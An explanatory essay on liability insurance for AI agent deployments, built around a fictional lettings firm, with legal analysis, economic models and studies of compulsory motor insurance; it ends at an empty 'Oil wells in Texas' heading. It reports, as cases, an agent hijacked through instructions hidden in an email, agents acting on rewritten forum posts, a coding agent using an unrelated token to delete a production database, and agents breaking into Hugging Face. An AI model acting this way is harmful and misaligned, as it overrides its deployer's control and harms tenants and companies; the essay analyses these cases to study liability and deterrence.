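# Liability insurance for AI deployments and the deterrence of deliberate misuse

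## Who misuses an AI agent, who is liable and what insurance does

Liability insurance pays damages that the insured owes to other people. Businesses have long bought it to cover road accidents, faulty goods and professional mistakes, and some now buy it for their AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as sending messages, running code or moving money. The business that puts an agent to work, for itself or for its customers, is the agent's deployer. Anyone who gains control of an agent with access to a bank account can use it to steal, and the victims will try to recover their money from the deployer. Whether insuring the deployer makes such thefts more or less common is disputed, and the answer may depend on who intended the harm.

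### Four situations

Larkfield Lettings is a fictional company that manages rented flats. Its AI agent writes to tenants, pays contractors and returns deposits. Larkfield rents the agent from a software vendor, which built it on a model from a large AI developer.

Larkfield's owner might use the agent to defraud 600 former tenants by having it write to them, demand cleaning charges they don't owe, and collect the money. The tenants could sue both the owner and the company for fraud. This is deliberate misuse, meaning use of an agent by a person who intends harm or knows that harm will follow, and here the wrongdoer is also the policyholder.

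An employee or a customer might misuse the agent instead. A bookkeeper might have it send deposit refunds to a private account, or a tenant might pose as a flatmate in the chat and redirect the flatmate's refund. Both intend harm that Larkfield does not. The flatmate can sue the thief, but will probably sue Larkfield too, since Larkfield held the money and its agent released it on very little proof.

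An outsider might take over the agent with a stolen password, or with instructions hidden in an email that the agent acts on, and use it to send every tenant new bank details for the rent from Larkfield's own address. The outsider intends the harm but is often abroad or unknown, so Larkfield and its vendor are the likely defendants. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes a real case of this weakness at Moltbook, a forum launched in January 2026 on which AI agents post and humans only read. An exposed database key allowed anyone who found it to rewrite the posts that agents were reading and acting on.

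In another version of the case, nobody means any harm. The agent reads the wrong spreadsheet column as unpaid rent and sends eviction notices to 200 tenants who have paid, and some of them move out at their own expense. Larkfield is again the obvious defendant, perhaps along with the vendor. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a real accident at PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, its coding agent ran into a credential problem, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the firm's production database.

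An accident can turn into deliberate misuse without anyone giving a new instruction. Suppose the owner hears about the false eviction notices after a day and lets the agent carry on because frightened tenants are paying late fees. The owner now knows that harm will follow. American tort law (the law of civil wrongs) treats people who go ahead knowing that a result is substantially certain as if they had intended it. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) cites this rule as one of the ways courts ascribe intention.

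### The rules that decide who pays

Most claims against Larkfield would allege negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that causes someone a loss. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) expect American courts to focus on whether a firm omitted a particular precaution. A court is unlikely to find it careless to use an agent at all, just as courts do not weigh the risks and benefits of every car trip. The missing precaution might be a cap on daily payments or a phone call before bank details change. The tenants must show that a reasonable firm would have taken it and that it would have prevented their loss, which is difficult while preventing misuse remains a largely unsolved technical problem. American courts are also slower to award negligence damages for lost money alone than for injury, so the tenants would probably sue on their leases as well.

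Under strict liability, defendants are liable for harm however careful they were. Sellers of defective products face a version of it, and so do people who blast with dynamite. Under the usual American test, an activity like blasting qualifies if it is out of the ordinary and carries a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful. Weil and colleagues doubt that most courts would put AI agents in that class unless some major event pushed them to. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University who also advises the insurer Relm, thinks courts should. In an interview with Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Lior compares an AI agent to a pet tiger, whose owner pays for a bite however good the cage was. Lior expects the law to move to negligence once the safety equipment has matured, as it did with cars.

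Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, employers are also liable for wrongs that their staff commit within the scope of employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong. That scope includes acts that further some purpose of the employer and excludes major departures from the work. If a Larkfield clerk uses the agent to send tenants false threats of court action in order to meet a target for collecting arrears, Larkfield is probably liable. The bookkeeper who steals deposits serves no purpose of Larkfield's, so the tenants would have a better chance with a negligence claim that Larkfield supervised the bookkeeper badly.

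### Why the agent's acts belong to somebody else

*Respondeat superior*, the doctrine that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs, does not fit AI agents easily. It applies only if the employee has committed a wrong, and Weil and colleagues noted in November 2024 that no court had ever held software liable for one. The standard American summary of agency law describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more confident that existing doctrines, including *respondeat superior*, can attribute an AI agent's conduct to a human principal without making the agent a legal person. A good deal of money depends on which view is right, because an employer pays for a clerk's wrong however carefully it trained the clerk, whereas the owner of a tool generally pays only for the owner's own carelessness.

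Both sides agree that a person or firm is responsible for what the agent does. Ayres and Balkin reason that much of the law makes liability depend on intent, and AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so a firm could escape its duties by replacing a clerk with software. They would therefore hold the people behind the program to objective standards of conduct, and they name three grounds of liability. Larkfield would be bound by contracts the agent makes on its behalf, and it would be liable for training or supervising the agent poorly. The vendor, which hosts the agent for others to use, would have to make it reasonably safe against foreseeable harm.

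Courts have been unreceptive to the opposite view. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had relied on wrong fare information from the airline's chatbot. The airline suggested in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The Canadian tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court found Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. A California statute, *Assembly Bill No. 316* (California Legislature, 2025), similarly bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still contest causation and foreseeability and point to the fault of others. After a takeover, Larkfield could therefore argue that the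 thief was at fault, but not that the agent caused the harm autonomously.

Li considers the principle beyond serious dispute, while PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes the question of who is liable as wide open. They address different questions. Nobody expects software to pay damages, but it is unsettled how to divide them between Larkfield, its vendor, the model's developer and the person typing. Lior calls this the "many hands" problem.

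### The law in December 2026

Europe's plan for a special AI liability law has failed, at least for now. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made it easier for victims to prove fault, but formally withdrew it in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the Parliament called for a new liability act, and a leading centre-right member replied that the existing AI Act was enough. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the revived interest partly to an incident that summer in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

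A revised Product Liability Directive starts to apply this month, covering products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) brought that date forward by one day. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Victims must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. The manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to them, and that liability is not reduced if a third party, such as a hacker exploiting a security flaw, contributed to the damage.

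This protection after a takeover does not extend to the rent that tenants paid into a thief's account. The directive covers death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the destruction of private data, but not pure economic loss such as theirs. Larkfield might also fall outside the directive altogether, since a firm counts as a manufacturer only if it develops the product, has it made, puts its own name on it as the maker or substantially modifies it. To recover money that agents lose, Europeans must rely on national law and on their contracts, which may leave the loss with the customer. JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the losses themselves, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

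Douglas cites a July 2026 study of 559 U.S. federal opinions in which AI figured in the parties' arguments, which found that judges relied mainly on existing doctrines. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties want Congress to go further and make the makers and users of advanced AI models civilly and criminally liable for the models' misuse.

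### What a liability policy does

Suppose Larkfield has $2 million in assets and buys a policy with a premium of $30,000 a year. Larkfield must pay the first $25,000 of any loss, the deductible, and the insurer will pay at most $1 million, the limit. An outsider then takes over the agent and diverts $1.4 million of rent, and a court orders Larkfield to compensate the tenants in full because it had no check on changes to bank details. Larkfield pays the first $25,000, the insurer pays $1 million and Larkfield must pay the remaining $375,000.

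Under many policies the insurer also has a duty to defend. It must hire and pay lawyers for Larkfield as soon as a claim alleges something the policy might cover, even if the allegation later proves groundless. This matters in misuse cases because a tenant's lawyer will often allege both fraud and negligence in the same complaint, before anyone knows which it was. Some policies pay defence costs on top of the limit, while others count them against it, which leaves less for the victims.

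Exclusions list what the insurer will not pay for. Nearly all policies exclude harm that the insured meant to cause, so they would not cover the owner's invented cleaning charges. A policy may also exclude losses caused by AI altogether. Any cover for those losses is called affirmative if the policy expressly includes them, and silent if an ordinary policy neither includes nor excludes them. Douglas cites an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risks is silent. The insurer probably priced a silent policy before asking whether Larkfield had an agent or who could give it orders.

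### Three hypotheses about deterrence

Deterrence is the reduction in harmful acts or carelessness that comes from expecting to bear the cost. Larkfield could prevent the takeover loss by phoning tenants before acting on any change of bank details, which would cost $15,000 a year. If the $1.4 million loss has a 2% chance of happening each year, it costs an uninsured Larkfield $28,000 a year on average, so the calls are worth making. With the policy above, Larkfield's share of the loss is only $400,000, or $8,000 a year on average, so the calls would cost more than they save. The hypothesis that insurance weakens deterrence rests on this lost incentive, which economists call moral hazard.

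The opposite hypothesis is that insurers restore the incentive and may add to it. If Larkfield's insurer takes $10,000 off the premium for firms that make the calls, the calls are again worth their cost. The insurer might also refuse to cover a firm that skips them. Weil and colleagues likewise argue that premiums tied to safety standards and certification would reward responsible development. Insurance may also matter more where the firm is judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay the damages it may owe. A company with $50,000 in the bank stands to lose $50,000 however large the theft, so liability alone gives it little reason to make the calls, while an insurer with $1 million at stake has a reason to insist on them.

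That example concerns only Larkfield's precautions against someone else's crime. An owner planning a fraud weighs the takings against the risk of prison, and a discount for phone calls will hardly affect the decision. Such an owner might care, though, whether an insurer would end up paying the victims.

The third possibility is that insurance barely changes the amount of deliberate harm and mainly changes who pays for it. If the insurer compensates the 600 tenants for the invented charges and cannot recover the money from the owner, honest letting agents who buy the same cover pay for the fraud through their premiums. If the insurer refuses and the owner has spent the money, the tenants bear the loss. Either way, part of the cost is socialised, meaning that people who did nothing wrong pay it. This can happen whether insurance weakens or strengthens deterrence, so a fall in the number of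 frauds would not show that the socialised cost had gone away.

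## Theory: when insurance weakens care and when it strengthens it

Much of the theory on this question comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. In *On Liability and Insurance*, Shavell (1982) asked how liability and insurance together change the incentive to prevent accidents, both when insurers know how their customers behave and when they don't. Later papers extended the analysis to firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause. The models concern accidents that cost money to prevent, so they fit a deployer whose agent is taken over by a thief better than one who deliberately uses an agent to steal.

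### The choice of care

In the basic model a company spends x dollars a year on precautions. The chance of harm, p(x), falls as spending rises, though each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. If the harm happens it costs the victims L dollars, and the company must compensate them in full, however careful it was. On average the company therefore pays

x + p(x)L

a year, and it chooses the x that makes this sum smallest. It goes on spending for as long as another dollar lowers the expected harm by more than a dollar. Because the sum contains both the precautions and the harm, the cheapest choice for the company is also the cheapest for society.

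Suppose an outsider could take over a lettings company's AI agent and cause $10 million of harm. The chance of this is 2% a year, and a $60,000 safeguard, such as software that holds unusual payments until a person approves them, would cut it to 1%. Expected harm would fall from $200,000 a year to $100,000, so society gains if the company buys the safeguard. Whether the company gains depends on its assets and its insurance.

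| Company | Average yearly cost of misuse to the company, without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Saving | Spends $60,000 on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m in assets, uninsured | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| $2m in assets, uninsured | $40,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | No |
| Full cover, flat premium | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 | No |
| Full cover, insurer passes on half the saving | $200,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 | No |
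| Full cover, insurer passes on all the saving | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | Yes |

These figures assume strict liability. Under negligence the incentive is stronger if the court thinks a reasonable company would have had the safeguard. A company that buys it owes nothing after a theft, so a solvent company saves the whole $200,000.

### Whether the insurer can see the safeguard

With full cover at a flat premium, the company pays $200,000 a year whatever it does, so it saves nothing by buying the safeguard. An insurer that can see the safeguard might instead charge $200,000 without it and $100,000 with it. The company then has the same financial incentive to buy the safeguard as a solvent uninsured company, except that it pays for the expected harm in yearly premiums. In *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, Shavell concludes that cover of this kind leads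 companies to take every precaution that is worth its cost, and that the state has no reason to restrict such cover.

An insurer might pass on only part of the $100,000 saving. Our company buys the safeguard only if its premium falls by more than $60,000, so the insurer must pass on more than 60% of the saving. Competition should push insurers towards passing on all of it, but only if rival insurers can see the safeguard too. If only the current insurer has inspected the company, its rivals don't know to offer the lower price.

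Insurers that cannot see a customer's precautions can set its premium by its claims record instead. This practice, called experience rating, works poorly for rare losses. Over ten years, a company with a 2% yearly risk of theft has an 82% chance of suffering none, and a company with the safeguard has a 90% chance. An insurer can therefore learn very little from a clean record about whether a company bought the safeguard.

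Another remedy is to insure only part of the loss. In Shavell's example, a $1,000 device cuts the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10% to 7%. A buyer with full cover would not install it, so the insurer would have to charge $10,000. A buyer with $60,000 of cover still has $40,000 at stake and does install it, so the insurer can charge $4,200. A cautious buyer may well prefer the smaller policy, and would then take some care even though nobody checks.

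*AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (Ge and Zhu, 2023) applies the same reasoning to AI. In its model, the insurer sees the losses that a medical diagnosis system causes but not the effort its maker puts in, such as collecting more training data. The insurer sets the premium and the insured share of each loss together, knowing that the maker will then choose the effort that suits it best. Under such a contract, a lettings company with $10 million in assets would buy the safeguard only if the policy covered less than 40% of the loss, which is poor protection for a business that wants insurance to survive a $10 million claim. Ge and Zhu also leave attacks by outsiders to cyber insurance, so their model fits Larkfield's mistaken eviction notices better than its stolen rent.

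Insurers can also check after a loss and refuse to pay if the customer skipped a precaution it had promised. Shavell notes that this gives customers the same incentive as checking beforehand, but the argument assumes that they can pay for the harm themselves. A company with $10 million that breaks its promise has a 2% chance each year of losing everything, an expected loss of $200,000, so it buys the $60,000 safeguard. Larkfield has only $2 million, so its expected loss from breaking the same promise is $40,000 a year, less than the safeguard costs. For companies like Larkfield, a lower premium in advance is a better incentive than the threat of a refused claim.

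### Companies that cannot pay

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adapts the model to judgment-proof injurers by replacing the harm L with the injurer's assets whenever those are smaller. Larkfield therefore minimises x + p(x) × $2 million. The safeguard would pay for itself only if Larkfield had more than $6 million in assets under strict liability, or more than $3 million under negligence. Limited assets also have a small effect in the other direction, because Larkfield can't lose in court what it has already spent on a safeguard. At a 1% chance of a theft, that makes a $60,000 safeguard about $600 cheaper.

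A judgment-proof company may also run an agent that it should not run at all. Suppose Larkfield's agent saves it $90,000 a year in wages. Without insurance, the risk of theft costs Larkfield only $40,000 a year, so it keeps the agent even though the expected harm to other people is $200,000.

Insurance could correct both errors. With $10 million of cover and a premium that followed its precautions, Larkfield would buy the safeguard. The agent would then cost $160,000 a year in premiums and precautions, so Larkfield would drop it. But Larkfield has no reason to buy this policy, because going uninsured costs it only $40,000 a year. Most of the premium would pay for harm that the tenants would otherwise bear. This is the main economic argument for compulsory liability insurance.

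A small policy would not make the safeguard worth buying. With a $1 million limit, Larkfield and its insurer together have about $3 million at stake, so the safeguard is worth only about $30,000 a year to them. Larkfield would need a little over $4 million of cover before the safeguard was worth buying.

If insurers cannot see precautions, compulsory full cover makes companies less careful. Suppose a cheaper measure, costing $15,000, would also halve the chance of a theft. Larkfield would buy it to save $20,000 if uninsured, but not if it had full cover at a flat premium. Compulsory cover might still do some good, because Larkfield would give up an agent that saves it only $90,000 rather than pay the $200,000 premium.

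Limited cover does less to weaken a poor company's incentive to take care. A $10 million theft would ruin Larkfield with or without a $1 million policy, so the policy hardly changes what it stands to lose. Shavell identifies a subtler loss of incentive, which is that paying the premium leaves the company with fewer assets to lose. Someone with $200,000 who pays a $30,000 premium has only $170,000 left to lose. At a 2% risk, Larkfield's $1 million policy would cost about $20,000, or 1% of its assets, so the effect on its care would be tiny. Insurance does more to weaken the incentive to prevent losses that a company could have paid for itself, as Larkfield could have paid for the $1.4 million takeover.

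Shavell compares compulsory insurance with a rule that companies must own a minimum amount of assets. If insurers can see what precautions companies take, the best insurance rule is better than the best asset rule, because insurance makes poorer companies more careful instead of only shutting them out. If insurers cannot see precautions, either rule may be better. An asset rule shuts out some companies that ought to operate, but it does not make the remaining ones careless.

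Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, adapt the model to precautions that limit the size of the harm instead of its probability. A cap on what an agent may pay out in a day is one such precaution. They find that the best policy may then be to ban judgment-proof people from the activity.

A government could also forbid liability insurance, which would keep all of a company's assets at stake. Shavell argues that this can be worthwhile if insurers cannot see precautions and the gain in care outweighs the extra risk companies bear. M. K. Polborn had concluded that a ban could never help, but Shavell replies that this result depends on harm having only one possible size. When a loss could be large or small, people may buy enough cover to make them careless and still be unable to pay for the worst cases.

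### An owner who means harm

An owner who plans a fraud gains from the harm and could prevent it without spending anything, by not committing the fraud. Suppose Larkfield's owner could make $300,000 by having the agent send tenants false demands and eviction threats, and that the tenants would suffer $10 million of harm, mostly through lost homes and legal costs. Suppose also that the owner has a 10% chance of being held liable in court. This example ignores prison for now.

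An owner with $10 million, including the company's assets, would pay $1 million on average and does better to stay honest. An owner with $2 million can lose no more than that, which averages $200,000, so the fraud is profitable. Even if the court could also seize the $300,000 in proceeds, the average loss would rise only to $230,000, still less than the proceeds.

Each owner now buys a liability policy for the full $10 million, with the usual exclusion for intentional harm. If the exclusion holds, the insurer pays nothing and each owner is in the same position as before, so the richer one stays honest and the poorer one still commits the fraud. If the exclusion fails, perhaps because nobody can prove intent, the insurer pays the tenants. The fraud is then profitable for the richer owner too, unless the insurer can recover the money from that owner.

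The exclusion therefore preserves the deterrence that liability already provided but does not add to it. For the poorer owner, it matters only in smaller frauds. An expected loss of $200,000 would deter a fraud that yielded $150,000, but only while the exclusion held.

An insurer can help deter fraud by refusing cover if the company cannot do business without it. Suppose the law required every lettings company to be insured. Insurers could then keep a known fraudster out of the trade by turning down the application. An owner with a clean record would also risk losing the chance to start again after a judgment. If that chance were worth $1.5 million to the poorer owner, a 10% risk of losing it would add $150,000 to the expected cost of the fraud, bringing the total to $350,000, which is more than the takings. Where companies may trade uninsured, a refusal does nothing to stop the fraud.

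Insurers have commercial reasons to exclude intentional harm even where no law requires it. Covering the owner's fraud would cost the insurer $1 million on average, and nobody would pay a $1 million premium to make $300,000 from it. If insurers could not tell who was planning fraud, and one customer in a hundred was, they would have to charge every customer an extra $10,000. As Shavell points out, honest customers lose nothing when a policy excludes such acts, because they can avoid committing them. They do want cover for negligence they cannot fully control, such as an employee's lapse or a court's mistake about how careful they were.

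Shavell also suspects that governments are right to forbid insurance against crime in many cases. Criminals often escape liability or have few assets, and insurers can see little of what a customer is planning. Because prison still threatens people with no money to lose, criminal law is a more plausible deterrent for poorer owners than any term in an insurance policy.

### What makes insurers look

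Whether insurers can observe their customers' precautions depends partly on how hard they try. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) offers a framework for predicting when they will make the effort. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that would gain if more AI companies bought cover, though the company did not fund the research.

Trout starts from an ideal market in which everyone is well informed and pays for the harm they cause. Companies in that market already take the right amount of care, so insurance cannot improve on it. Insurers can raise care only if something is keeping it too low. A company may be judgment-proof, or its managers may be overconfident or expect the government to rescue them. Companies may also underinvest in safety research because rivals can copy the results. Even then, insurance raises care only if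 the insurer's efforts, such as inspections, risk-based premiums and safety research, outweigh the moral hazard that its policy creates.

Larkfield has plenty of room for improvement. It has few assets, and most of the people it might harm are tenants, who did not choose it. Trout expects liability and insurance to matter less when the victims are a company's own customers, because customers can take their business elsewhere. Landlords choose Larkfield, and they may not notice what happens to a tenant's deposit.

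Larkfield's insurer, however, has little reason to help it become safer. Inspecting a small company costs nearly as much as inspecting a large one and saves far less. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention, and Larkfield's limit is $1 million. Competition can also discourage insurers from making customers safer, because a rival can wait until a customer is safer and then offer it a lower premium. Attackers also change their methods, which makes it hard to know which precautions will still be worth paying for next year.

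Trout finds that specialised insurers do better, as do mutuals, which are owned by their customers. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only nuclear power, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts premiums based on the findings. No insurer could afford to treat every lettings company that way. Inspecting the vendor whose software hundreds of them use might work better. Trout, however, writes mainly about the developers of the most advanced models and proposes compulsory cover for them.

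### Accidents and attacks

Trout claims that insurance can reduce harm only from accidents, not intentional attacks or misuse, because people cannot insure themselves against harm they intend to cause. "Insurers will never replace the police", Trout writes. Self-interest is unlikely to explain this claim, since an AI insurer has more to gain from the opposite one. How much of the claim is true depends on who is misusing the agent.

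It is largely right about an owner who defrauds tenants, since the most an insurer can do is refuse cover.

That claim is too strong for the bookkeeper who steals deposits, the tenant who impersonates a flatmate and the outsider who takes over the agent. None of these people can buy insurance for their crimes, but Larkfield can insure against its own failure to stop them. For Larkfield the theft is an accident, and the $60,000 safeguard reduces the risk whatever the thief intends. An insurer that rewards the safeguard can therefore reduce deliberate harm by making more attempts fail, even if it doesn't deter any thieves. Trout comes close to this view later in the article, describing insurers' efforts to limit kidnapping and concluding only that insurers face "significant additional hurdles" when losses involve crime.

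The mistaken eviction notices are the kind of accident Trout has in mind, until the owner learns about them and lets the agent carry on. The harm then probably counts as intentional, so the insurer may have grounds to refuse payment. That gives the owner a reason to stop the agent, but also a reason not to read the agent's reports in the first place.

### Insurance that attracts crime

The model above assumes that only the company's precautions affect the chance of a theft. But insurance may also encourage outsiders to commit the crime, which economists call third-party moral hazard. For example, kidnappers may prefer a victim whose insurer will pay a large ransom. Trout cites anecdotal evidence that bans on kidnap insurance may have reduced kidnapping, but notes that insurers in the main markets where such insurance is legal have worked hard to limit the problem.

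In the lettings example, suppose criminals learn which companies have cover, and this raises an insured company's yearly risk from 2% to 3%. Expected harm rises by $100,000, the same amount the safeguard would save. The company could buy the safeguard and still be no safer than it was without insurance.

This danger seems greater with extortion than with theft. An attacker who takes over Larkfield's agent and locks its records wants to know whether Larkfield can pay a ransom, and an insurance policy makes that more likely. But a thief who diverts the tenants' rent already has the money and has no reason to care who compensates the tenants.

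Precautions can also shift crime to other targets. If Larkfield holds back unusual payments, thieves may try a competitor that does not. An insurer that covered every lettings company would take this into account, but one that covered only a few would count the safeguard as a success even if the thief moved on to a competitor it did not cover. Trout reports that cyber insurers have so far struggled to overcome these coordination problems.

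### Reducing liability instead of harm

Shavell's basic model assumes that a company pays for all the harm it causes, so it can pay less only by causing less harm. In practice a company can also pay less by making itself harder to sue. Suppose Larkfield's richer competitor can pay lawyers $20,000 a year to handle every incident report, which keeps the reports confidential, so tenants can prove their case only half the time. Its expected payments fall from $200,000 to $100,000. This saves as much as the safeguard would, at a third of the price, but doesn't reduce the thefts.

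The lawyers also make the safeguard less attractive. Once only half of the claims succeed, the safeguard cuts expected payments from $100,000 to $50,000. That saving is less than the safeguard's $60,000 cost, so a company that would otherwise have bought it now has a financial reason not to.

An uninsured company faces the same temptation, but an insurer deals with many similar claims and may know better than any one customer how to defeat them. Trout cites research that found cyber insurers hiring lawyers who buried damaging information, and employment liability insurers mostly coaching employers to avoid lawsuits instead of helping them treat staff better. Insurers might even resist a new safety measure if adopting it would raise the standard of care that courts expect of everyone.

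Trout regards this as the most serious way insurance can fail as a form of regulation, and recommends stricter and clearer liability as a remedy. Under strict liability, Larkfield would gain little by hiding evidence of carelessness, but it could still benefit from hiding the theft or making it hard to show that its agent was involved. Insurers also run a legal risk when they try to reduce harm, because a court may hold them liable for safety advice that turns out to be bad, which can discourage them from giving any.

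## Law changes: what happened when insurance became compulsory

In theory, compulsory insurance can make people more careful or less careful, depending on how much they own and on what their insurers can see. American states made insurance compulsory at different times, so researchers can test this by comparing accidents in states that had changed the law with accidents in states that had not. The main studies concern motorists, oil and gas producers and owners of underground fuel tanks. None of them concerns AI agents, but a small business that has to insure its agent is in much the same position as one that has to insure its fuel tank.

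### Motorists who had to buy cover

Massachusetts made motor liability insurance compulsory in 1927. Most other states waited until the 1970s or later, and by 1997, 45 states required it. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used these different dates to test whether insurance makes drivers less careful. Their data cover the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998.

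Cohen and Dehejia used the compulsory-insurance laws as an instrument, meaning something that changes how many people have insurance but affects road deaths in no other way. If deaths rise after such a law, the rise presumably comes from the change in insurance. Comparing states with many and few uninsured drivers would be misleading, because people may buy insurance where the roads are dangerous.

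The method estimates the effect only for drivers who buy insurance because the law requires it. The estimate doesn't cover drivers who would have bought insurance anyway or those who ignore the law. This is the right group to study when considering compulsory AI cover, since a mandate would change the position only of deployers that now choose to go without.

Many states limited drivers' liability in the same years, so Cohen and Dehejia left out the states and years in which such limits applied. They adjusted for lasting differences between states, national trends, and factors such as income, crime and the share of young people. They also looked for signs that a jump in deaths or uninsured drivers had prompted states to pass the laws, and found none.

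Compulsory insurance laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of 12.9%, so about four in five uninsured drivers stayed uninsured. States that checked for insurance when people registered a vehicle cut the share by a further 1.7 points. Asking for proof of insurance after an accident made no measurable difference.

Road deaths rose by about 2% for each percentage point fall in the share of drivers without insurance. Adjusting for miles driven barely changed this figure, which suggests that newly insured drivers drove less carefully and not just further.

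### How solid the 2% is

Multiplying those two results implies that a compulsory-insurance law raised road deaths by about 5%. But when Cohen and Dehejia directly compared deaths with and without the laws, they found almost no change. They had expected an unclear result because the laws could make some drivers less careful and others more careful. Newly insured drivers had less to lose from an accident, while drivers who stayed uninsured were now breaking the law and had a new reason to avoid accidents.

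That explanation doesn't account for the gap between the two results. With a single instrument, the method divides the laws' effect on deaths by their effect on insurance, so anything that hides the effect on deaths should shrink the final estimate too. The gap more likely comes from the data. The direct comparison covers 803 state-years (one state in one year), whereas the 2% estimate covers only the 489 with figures on uninsured drivers, which begin in 1976. The two calculations also adjust for slightly different factors.

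The estimate also depends on which years are included. When Cohen and Dehejia looked only at the four-year window around each law, it shrank by almost four-fifths and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They attributed this to losing most of their observations. A smaller sample would explain why the estimate became less certain, but not why it became so much smaller.

The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Suppose that one driver in 100 buys insurance because of the law. If those drivers were average, they would account for 1% of road deaths, and they would have to become three times as deadly to raise total deaths by 2%. As Cohen and Dehejia suggest, uninsured drivers may already have been more dangerous than average, but even drivers who were three times as dangerous would have to become two-thirds more dangerous still. The study is therefore better evidence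 that insurance can make drivers less careful than evidence of how much less careful they become.

### The dispute over no-fault laws

By 1975, 16 states had also adopted no-fault insurance. Under these laws, each driver's own insurer pays for the driver's injuries, whoever caused the accident, and victims can sue only if their losses pass some threshold. Insurance can weaken the deterrent effect of liability only if the threat of being sued makes drivers more careful. No-fault laws help to show whether it does, because they reduce that threat.

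Researchers have disagreed about whether no-fault laws increase road deaths. Landes found in 1982 that they did, but Zador and Lund repeated the analysis in 1986 with more years of data and found the opposite. Neither Kochanowski and Young nor Derrig and colleagues found a significant effect, but in 2001 Cummins, Phillips and Weiss found an increase. Studies of Quebec, and of Australia and New Zealand, also found increases.

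Cohen and Dehejia thought earlier American studies had failed to separate the effects of two changes, because most states brought in no-fault rules and compulsory insurance together. They compared no-fault states with states that had compulsory insurance alone, and found about 6% more deaths under no-fault, which would be 2,400 to 3,200 more a year nationally. Deaths also rose more in states that made it harder to sue. But within the four-year window, the estimate was less than a third as large and not statistically significant.

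The NBER digest *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities* gives the increase as 10%, but both the NBER working paper and the journal article, Cohen and Dehejia (2004), give 6%.

### Later studies of drivers

An Israeli company gave free car insurance to its higher-ranking staff, which allowed a different kind of test. *Identifying Moral Hazard in Car Insurance Contracts* (Weisburd, 2012) compared 755 employees who had this benefit with 290 lower-ranking colleagues who bought their own insurance from the same insurer. After an accident, employees with the benefit paid a deductible of about $120. The others paid about $160, plus another $80 to $400 in higher premiums the next year. Because the employer decided who got the benefit, bad drivers could not choose it for themselves.

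*Identifying moral hazard in car insurance contracts* (2015) found that each $100 off the cost of an accident raised the yearly chance of having one by 1.7 percentage points, or about 10% of the average accident rate of 16.3%. The 2012 draft had put the increase at 3.4 to 3.7 points. The benefit was worth an average of $235 per accident, so by the published estimate it would have raised accidents by about a quarter.

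However, these are only the accidents that drivers reported to the insurer. An employee whose premium would rise after a claim has good reason to pay for a small dent and not report it. Weisburd reasoned that a real change in driving would show up mostly in small accidents, where only money is at stake, but a change in reporting would show up there too.

Jin (2023), in *Re-examining Moral Hazard under Inattention*, avoided this problem by measuring behaviour directly, using phone sensors to detect when drivers for a ride service were holding their phones at the wheel. After changes to insurance requirements in several states, the drivers' cover for their own medical bills fell from $250,000 to the new state minimum, which was zero in some states. In three states this raised a driver's expected losses by more than $1 per trip. Phone use did not change, even in those three states. A single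 text message warning drivers about their phone use cut it by 15% for at least a month.

Jin concludes that drivers do not respond to the cost of accidents because they are not thinking about accidents. But the drivers learned of the change from an email the night before, and some may never have read it. Their cover for harm to other people also stayed close to unlimited, so the study tests their response to the cost of their own injuries, not to liability. Jin's criticism of claims data does not apply to Cohen and Dehejia, who counted deaths.

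If Jin is right, insurance may do little to make a clerk read an AI agent's payments before approving them. A reminder on the approval screen might help more than a lower premium.

### Drunk driving

Drunk driving is the closest driving parallel to deliberate misuse. Most drunk drivers do not want to hurt anyone, but they know they are putting others at risk. If insurance made people more willing to drive drunk, that would be a reason to worry about its effect on deployers who knowingly let a harmful agent run.

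None of these studies isolates drunk driving. Cohen and Dehejia count all road deaths together and adjust for drinking only by including each state's alcohol consumption in one version of the analysis. The NBER paper suggests that drivers with less liability may be more likely to drink and drive, but does not test this. Weisburd compares small accidents with large ones. Jin chose to study phone use partly because sensors can identify it much more reliably than drunk driving.

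### Oil wells in Texas

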